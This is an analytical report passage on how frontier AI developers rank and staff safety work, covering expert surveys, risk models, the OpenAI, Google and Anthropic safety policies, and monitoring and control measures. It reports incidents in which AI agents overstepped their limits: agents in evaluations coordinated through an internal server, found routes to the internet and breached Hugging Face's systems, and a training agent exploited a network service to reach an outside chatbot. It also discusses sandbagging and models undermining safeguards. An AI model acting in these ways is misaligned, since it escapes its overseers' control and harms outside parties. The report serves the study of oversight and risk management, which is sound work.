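The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, did ask about tractability, for areas of research rather than for risks. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew:

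- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The highest score, 21.25 out of 25, went to research on forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

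The results include research on both example risks. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities scored 20.2, and tests for cyber abilities scored 19.1. But only three people rated the weapons tests and only four rated the cyber tests. The order would have reversed if one respondent had rated the importance of the weapons tests one point lower.

Ratings for importance and tractability often differed for security work. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing model weights scored 4.50 and 3.25. The two ratings were closer for tests of dangerous capabilities, where both were high, and for some theoretical work on how models learn, where both were low. A company ranking by importance alone would have put access control above almost everything else, but it ranked 44th for promise.

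Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a paper that the security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, with input from more than 20 experts. It reports a similar split. The most cost-effective priorities were basic shared resources, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tended to need large institutions or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out.

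The low tractability ratings depend on the budget. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about a budget of $10 million over two years, and suggested that the difficult security problems need larger and longer programmes. A frontier developer can afford to spend far more, so it could reasonably rank them higher. Respondents also disagreed most about some of this security work. The variance for datacentre security was above 2 for both importance and tractability, compared with 0.38 and 0.20 for research on detecting hidden abilities in models. An average importance score of about 4 can mean that everyone thinks an area is fairly important, or that several people consider it vital and a few think it nearly worthless.

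### Breaking a scenario into steps

People find it hard to estimate the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. They may do better with smaller questions, such as how many groups would attempt an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides cybercrime against large corporations into six steps in this way, but includes estimates for only one of them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built complete models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors, shown here with invented numbers for the two example risks:

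| | Grid attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try | 30 | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Damage per success | $9 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $810 million | $100 million |

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step. An attacker might have a 30% chance of getting into the utility's network, then a 10% chance of reaching the control systems from there, then a 10% chance of causing a blackout, for an overall chance of 0.3%.

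Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how it would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

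According to the models, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But the experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, probably because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate several experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

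The totals are so uncertain because multiplying the factors compounds their errors. Suppose each of the four factors in the table could be three times too high or too low. If all four were off by that much in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total would plausibly be within about nine times the true value in either direction. The two example risks differ only by a factor of eight, so the model can't be used to establish which is larger.

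Breaking a risk into steps can help a developer choose between safeguards against the same attack, even if the developer doesn't know how many groups might attempt it. A safeguard that halves the chance of success also halves the expected loss, whether there are 30 such groups or 300. One that reduces the damage per attack by a fifth cuts the expected loss by only a fifth, so the developer can prefer the first. Breaking a risk into steps also shows people exactly where they disagree, which an overall rating of "medium" conceals.

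### Starting from a limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start with a risk tolerance, a limit on acceptable risk that regulators would ideally set. The US aviation regulator, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer then uses risk models to turn the tolerance into two measurable thresholds: a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work.

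Any two of three values determine the third: the risk society accepts, the model's capability and the company's level of security. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which society accepts a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage. Risk modelling might show that once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the company needs a particular level of security to stay within that limit. If it can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

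Setting a tolerance for each risk allows risks to be ranked by how far they exceed it, rather than by their size. Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year for the grid attack and 0.01% for the biological attack. At 9% and 0.1%, the grid attack is nine times over its tolerance and the biological attack ten times, so the biological attack now ranks slightly higher. The order depends on tolerances that someone has to choose and defend, but this makes the choice more visible than it is in the colours of a risk matrix.

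Under this approach, a developer without enough staff to bring both risks within their limits has to wait and can't trade one against the other. But the framework gives little guidance on how to order the work during the wait, or whether to keep reducing a risk that is already within its limit. It also depends on links between test scores and real harm, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge are still hard to establish. Indicators can become outdated quickly. Ten months after Campos and colleagues published the Cybench example, Murray and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 55% to 60%.

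### What a rough ranking can support

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. In Saeri and colleagues' summary of the framework, organisations must triage because their resources are finite and risks vary in severity. NIST asks them to order their responses by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available, but gives no formula for combining these. Saeri and colleagues also cite ISO 31000, an international standard, as advising organisations to divide effort in proportion to expected harm.

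Proportional division can work well. In the earlier example of six teams and risks with expected losses of 100, 60 and 20, it puts about three teams on the largest risk, two on the next and one on the smallest. That prevents 67.7 units of harm, compared with 68.4 for the best division. But if each team on the largest risk removed only 1% of it instead of 10%, the same split would prevent about 44 units when 61 were possible, and developers couldn't detect the problem from likelihood and severity alone.

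A developer can test a ranking by working out how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. Suppose one more team would cut the grid risk by 10%, preventing $81 million of expected loss, or the biological risk by 50%, preventing $50 million. Biological misuse would be the better choice for the team if that risk were just 1.7 times larger than estimated. Since the estimates could be off by up to ninefold, the developer has no good reason to move people who are already working on biological misuse. If the team would cut the biological risk by only 0.5%, working on the grid would prevent about 160 times as much expected loss, and it would remain the better choice even with very large errors in the estimates.

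A rough ranking can therefore help a company decide which risks to investigate first. It can also justify moving staff from one risk to another when the difference in what they would achieve is far larger than the plausible error. It can't reliably order risks with similar scores or determine how many people should work on each. A low rating alone isn't enough reason to stop working on a risk. A company that used the four-cell matrix and dropped everything rated low would have abandoned the grid attack, the larger of its two risks.

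## How do developers' written policies choose which risks to prepare for?

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The policies at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sort risks into groups rather than ranking them by expected harm. A risk's group determines what the company has to do about it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

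OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit procedure for sorting risks. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but had not published it by 9 November, the date of the latest announcement on its *Safety* news page, so the second version, from April 2025, remains in force.

The procedure starts with a broad assessment, for which OpenAI draws on its own research and on academics, industry bodies and the US government. If an ability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may make it a *Tracked Category*. It then measures the ability at each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for the moment when a model crosses a threshold. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes five criteria that make such an ability a priority for advance preparation, and a risk has to meet them all:

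- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible account of how the ability would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) would not let the same kind of attacker do the same harm at that scale or cost.
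- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The risk that a model helps someone make a known biological weapon meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. A novice could use a capable model as a tutor, and OpenAI can test the model on each stage from the first idea to the release of the agent. An outbreak could kill thousands, few novices could have caused one with the tools of 2021, and the harm could not be undone. By contrast, people who consult AI models about every decision might slowly lose the ability to judge things for themselves. The damage might be enormous, but the risk would fail the measurability criterion because nobody has a test that predicts how much damage a given model would cause.

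OpenAI's criteria are pass or fail. A risk counts as plausible if somebody can describe how it would come about, whether its chance of happening is one in ten or one in a million. None of the criteria concerns the marginal return on more work. "Net new" comes closest, but it concerns the harm that frontier AI adds, and a manager dividing staff needs to know how much harm another team would prevent. OpenAI can use the criteria to decide that biological misuse deserves a programme, but not to decide how many people the programme should have.

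Abilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become *Research Categories*. OpenAI lists five:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyberattack over many steps without human direction
- sandbagging, which means doing worse on safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
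- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons, a Tracked risk until 2025

For risks in its Research group, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm would happen, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. Closely related risks can fall into different groups. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a single category for model autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI split that category and kept only AI self-improvement in the Tracked group, partly because it had separate tests for that ability. It moved long-range autonomy and replication to the Research group because it had not yet fully worked out how they would cause harm.

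### What the High and Critical thresholds require

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing dangers, and one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
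| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of exploitable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

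OpenAI must have adequate security while it develops a model at the High threshold, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. Biological and cyber abilities require safeguards against malicious users before an external release, and cyber abilities also require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the only listed requirement is security. This is odd, because OpenAI's stated reason for that threshold is that safety research, operations and security must all be well advanced before a model reaches Critical.

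When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified them and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. It had still not updated the framework when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same announcement described the safeguards Astra needed. OpenAI had also paused some training in August, though it is debatable whether this counts as halting "further development".

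OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, having run the relevant tests only over the previous few days. Because of the Critical threshold, management turned its attention to cyber risk very quickly, but OpenAI had to decide much of what the threshold required after Astra had approached it.

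### Thresholds as a way of dividing effort

A developer that adopts a threshold commits future effort to a risk without knowing what else will need that effort at the time. The invented company described earlier prevents the most harm, 68.4 units, when it puts two of its six teams on risk A, three on B and one on C. If its policy required four teams on A once a model crossed a threshold for that risk, and the other two worked on B, the company would prevent 65 units, only 3.4 fewer. If the policy instead required four teams on C, the smallest risk, the total would drop to about 49.

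That calculation assumes that the extra teams must come from work on other risks. But a threshold also blocks the release, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to hire people or move engineers from products to safety. It can keep its six teams where they are and delay the launch until the added staff have finished the work, so the total safety effort grows. A fixed rule is also harder to change under launch pressure than a manager's estimate of marginal returns, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it.

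OpenAI's policy lets the company decide how much safety work to do on models below its thresholds. The 2025 revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in the actual work. If a model stays below the preset scores on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company take no further action. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but it decides how large that early effort is.

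OpenAI also keeps much discretion over risks above the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, welcomes the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If nobody has defined how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised, the rule guarantees a review but not how much work will follow. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, find that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

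### Two severity bars at one company

The severity criterion excludes many harms that most people would call disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the economic bar at hundreds of billions of dollars, but set the human bar only at the death or severe harm of "many individuals". The 2025 version kept the economic bar and raised "many" to thousands. OpenAI explains that it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size.

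OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's economic threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which is at least 200 times higher if that means at least $200 billion.

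The grid attack from the previous section would cause $9 billion of damage, which is well above the severity threshold in the Governance Framework but well below the one in the Preparedness Framework. The biological attack would presumably kill thousands and so meet both thresholds, although its expected loss is only an eighth of the grid attack's. Because a severity threshold ignores likelihood, it can lead a developer to prioritise the smaller of two risks. In practice the grid would still get some protection, because OpenAI needs only one sufficiently severe scenario to track a category, and safeguards against the worst cyberattacks should also stop many lesser ones.

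The lower bar changes which categories OpenAI covers. Harmful manipulation appears in the Governance Framework but not in the Preparedness Framework, from which OpenAI had removed persuasion. The Governance Framework also treats loss of control as a full category with its own tiers of ability, whereas most of its components are Research Categories in the Preparedness Framework.

But the lower bar has little effect on what OpenAI measures. For cyber and biological abilities, the top two of the Governance Framework's three tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The bottom cyber tier covers everything from information that is already public to material help with known methods of attack. The policy now includes smaller disasters, but OpenAI doesn't measure more finely how close a model is to causing one. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that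 the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the higher bar probably influences its own priorities more.

### Google's two kinds of level

To set its thresholds, Google first analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. It calls each threshold a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but less than severe. The name is easy to confuse with OpenAI's use of "Tracked" for its top group of risks.

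Google runs early warning tests and sets an alert threshold below each Critical level, to leave a margin before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the Critical level and draw up a response plan. If it reaches the Critical level, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For AI research abilities, Google must also prepare a safety case before high-risk use inside the company. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

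| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
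| AI research acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research automation | Can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google's reasons for these levels are closer to a judgement about marginal returns than anything in OpenAI's criteria. Well-resourced governments might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

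Google also notes that manipulation does its damage more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself, and it treats both as reasons against very costly security. OpenAI's fifth criterion reflects a similar concern, but it excludes harms that are both slow and reparable from the Tracked group, while Google keeps such harms in its policy and asks for less security.

Google has set Tracked levels for weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattack or manipulation, so an AI-enabled cyberattack that did significant but not severe harm would fall below all its thresholds. Google also argues that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. This resembles Hirshleifer's sea wall, since thieves who can't steal Google's model may steal a similar one from a company with weaker defences. Effort on security is therefore less valuable for any company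 that acts alone.

### DeepMind's reasons for putting misuse and misalignment first

For detailed safeguards, Google refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper divides severe risks by cause rather than by kind of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. In misalignment, the model knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. A mistake is harm that the model causes unknowingly. Structural risks arise from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing the behaviour of any one of them would not prevent the harm.

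Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where safeguards have to withstand an adversary, either the user or the model. They expect mistakes to be less likely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system thoroughly before relying on it, already works well against them. Developers have difficulty addressing structural risks with technical safeguards because no single user or model is at fault.

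These arguments are about how tractable and neglected each risk is, as well as how large it is. The argument about mistakes depends on companies doing the testing, and commercial pressure may lead them to do less of it. The argument about structural risks is a reason for developers to spend less on them only if governments or other institutions work on them.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also starts from threat models, or accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The version that took effect in February 2026 has four. A model might help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, or help better-resourced groups make new and far worse ones. It might commit sabotage in an organisation that relies on it heavily and gives it wide access. Or it might automate research in fields where sudden progress could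 threaten international security. Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, much as Google does with security.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports assess the danger from its models with their safeguards in place. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment research and policy, so the company ties some of its safety work to dates as well as to model capabilities.

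If a security project takes two years, a company that waits for a model to cross a threshold will start too late, while a company with a deadline has to start now. Deadlines also work for risks that nobody can yet measure, and they spread work more evenly, since work tied to a threshold gets a lower priority until a model gets close. At that point the work becomes very hard to avoid, whereas managers have more freedom to postpone work tied to a deadline. Anthropic can move its own deadlines, as it did in May 2026, and missing one doesn't by itself prevent a release.

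### Does measurability favour risks that are easy to test?

OpenAI's measurability criterion may steer effort towards whatever is easy to test. For example, a biologist can write exam questions about growing a pathogen. If nobody can write a good exam for some other danger, the pathogen will get the required safeguards even if the other danger is greater. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects to the removal of persuasion, arguing that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". If a company waits for a reliable test before it tracks a risk, the risk may already be a problem by the time the test is ready.

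OpenAI uses its Research Categories to prepare such risks for tracking. Keeping these categories separate makes sense because a company can't apply a threshold without a way to tell whether a model has crossed it. It would end up deciding case by case, as it would with no threshold. Research can also affect safeguards before a risk becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI lists two potential responses for a model that is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy could prompt a report on safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI could also require safeguards to hold up even if the model tries to undermine them.

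The reply would be more convincing if OpenAI had committed to a minimum effort on these categories. It promises to review them "periodically", but sets no deadline, staffing level or standard of evidence for promotion. Almost nineteen months after introducing the five categories, it had not published a version of the framework that promoted any of them. The research may have progressed slowly, or the framework may not have kept up with it.

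Sandbagging is a harder problem, because a model that deliberately fails tests makes everything else harder to measure. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option lets a company act on a risk it can't measure well, if it accepts that it will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model. Google uses the same idea in its Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out", given the model's abilities, that the model would significantly undermine human control, so poor tests become a reason to do more work on the risk.

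The Hugging Face breach suggests that the concern is practical. OpenAI was tracking cyber ability, but no person had directed the attack, so it also looks a lot like a case of long-range autonomy, which was still a Research Category when the breach happened. One incident is weak evidence about a whole policy, and nobody can show that more work on autonomy would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that doesn't depend on categories. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was working on a framework to codify this practice, which may or may not form part of the promised rewrite. Under such a rule, the decision to train a model would trigger safety work, whatever the tests had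 found. How easily a risk can be measured would still influence how staff spent their time, since it is easier to gather convincing evidence about dangers they already know how to test.

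## Where does the effort go, and what moves it?

The policies set out which risks a developer has to prepare for, but no frontier developer appears to publish a breakdown of its safety staff, budget or computing power by risk. Outsiders have to piece one together from research papers, announcements about staff and a few figures on computing power.

### Counting research papers

Papers are the easiest of these to count. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and found three gaps that companies had little incentive to fill: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, designing systems that are safe by construction, and studying what happens when AI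 systems interact (multi-agent safety).

The gap in multi-agent safety looks more serious since the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that were supposed to work separately left each other messages on an internal server. They shared ways to reach the internet and divided up the work. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Delaney and colleagues had pointed to the gap well before it caused any harm, but their count ended two years before the breach, so it can't establish that OpenAI was still neglecting the subject by then.

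*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broader set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. About one in eight, or 1,178, concerned safety and reliability. That share covers companies and universities together, so it doesn't measure what the companies devote to safety.

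The companies increasingly focused their research on work done before a release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on high-risk uses such as healthcare and finance, and on misinformation, addictive features and copyright. Many of these harms are common but individually modest. We might expect companies whose policies set a high threshold for severity to neglect them, but the study can't show that the policies caused the gaps.

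Papers are a poor guide to effort on security, monitoring and enforcement. Companies keep much of this work secret because publishing the details of their defences would help the people trying to get past them. The work also tends to produce working systems rather than findings. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which might not yield a single paper. A team that bans people who misuse a model may publish very little, even if it prevents more harm than a prolific research group. Part of the gap that Strauss and colleagues found may therefore reflect differences in how much is published rather than how much work is done. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on deployed models, which would help to settle the question.

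### Staff, budgets and computing power

Few direct figures show how developers divide their safety effort. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean a tenth or a half. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. No company scored above a C+ overall in 2025. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose and promise, so they provide little information about how a company divides its engineers among risks.

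Companies sometimes announce how many people they have moved. Anthropic reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Mathur reports that by the end of November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The two counts may include some of the same people. Reliability work may also include keeping the service running, which isn't safety effort in the sense used here. Anthropic didn't publish how many people already worked on each risk, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the newcomers would make.

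Headcount is also becoming a less informative measure of effort as AI systems do more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Ten security engineers with many agents might now achieve more than thirty without them. But the paper also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If a safety team can achieve only as much as its members can check, its headcount still matters a great deal.

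The most useful figure on computing power is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers (running a model to produce output). If monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's chips, monitoring would add about 5% to its total computing use. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real share, and the added computing varies a lot between kinds of work. The 20% estimate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to its Superalignment team, which was for 20% of all the computing power the company had secured by then.

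### Crossing a threshold

Anthropic shifted effort in response to a capability threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but couldn't do so for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the protections as a precaution, without having established that the model could provide such help.

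Anthropic aimed the safeguards against misuse narrowly at these weapons. It used classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time, to block help with making the weapons. It also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow a theft and give staff more time to notice it.

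The classifiers did little against cyberattack or manipulation, but the security controls also helped against other categories of risk, so a shift in effort prompted by one category can help against several.

OpenAI acted on similar grounds in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Both companies committed effort because their tests couldn't rule out a danger, even though the tests hadn't demonstrated one. This is sensible if missing a danger would be far worse than preparing unnecessarily, but it means a risk with inconclusive tests can take up a lot of effort.

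### After the Hugging Face breach

Before July 2026, OpenAI was already dividing its monitoring by estimated risk, concentrating on internal use of its best models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the most dangerous because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the breach began. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported.

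If the estimates were right, the equal-return rule would often recommend concentrating on the most dangerous work. The estimate was wrong, and the mistake was serious because OpenAI already had much of the missing safeguard. The company calculated that the system it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a later replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before, according to Business Today. Both results probably overstate how well monitoring would have worked in July, because OpenAI had since used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well the monitors spotted that kind of behaviour. Still, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that constantly checking agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring".

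Running the model with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses might also have helped, with less effort. OpenAI found that this could make its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these evaluations. But OpenAI runs the evaluations to learn what its models can do with few restraints, so adding restraints could defeat the purpose. Monitoring avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's abilities.

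OpenAI widened its monitoring in stages.

| Period in 2026 | Work monitored |
|---|---|
| Before the breach | Many frontier reinforcement learning runs and most internal use of coding agents |
| August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all inference with tools for Astra |
| October | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding assistant |
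| November | All inference by frontier models in research and internal deployment |

OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The details make it possible to partly separate the influence of the breach from that of concerns about Astra. OpenAI set the general requirement at the level of Sol, which is comparable in scale to the model mainly responsible for the breach. It added the requirement for Astra on 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold.

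On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The incident is better evidence for the monitors than the replays are, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it in advance. It also suggests that detection was no longer the weakest part of the response.

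In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a faster system for stopping research jobs. It cuts off a job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction, and jobs lose access if Control Room itself fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. OpenAI had proposed such documentation as good practice only six weeks earlier.

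In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said its mix of safeguards changes as a model approaches release. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, the company also investigates suspicious users, as 日本時事新聞 describes. Before the breach, some of OpenAI's strongest protections covered only released models. Much of the new effort went into the stages before release.

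### Legal duties

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also commit to giving the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power.

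The law seems to have changed which risks OpenAI lists. The four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework match those in the Code, including harmful manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework leaves out. But listing a risk doesn't mean that OpenAI has assigned staff to it. OpenAI also notes that the Preparedness Framework, which still guides its own approach, may define catastrophic risk differently.

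The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which wrote one framework for a California law and has a separate policy that it uses "for real". If companies treat legal documents as separate paperwork, requiring them to list a risk may lead them to write a report but do little else about the risk.

The Code's duty on resources could have more effect, because the companies' own policies mostly leave resources out. But it sets no minimum and no ratio between risks. A company might assign fifty people to cyberattack and two to manipulation, and argue that both numbers were appropriate. To show otherwise, a regulator would need evidence of what a third person working on manipulation would achieve. No developer appears to have publicly said that it moved staff because of this duty.

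### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was postponing pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the delay was not due to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic did not attribute the delay to a legal duty either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

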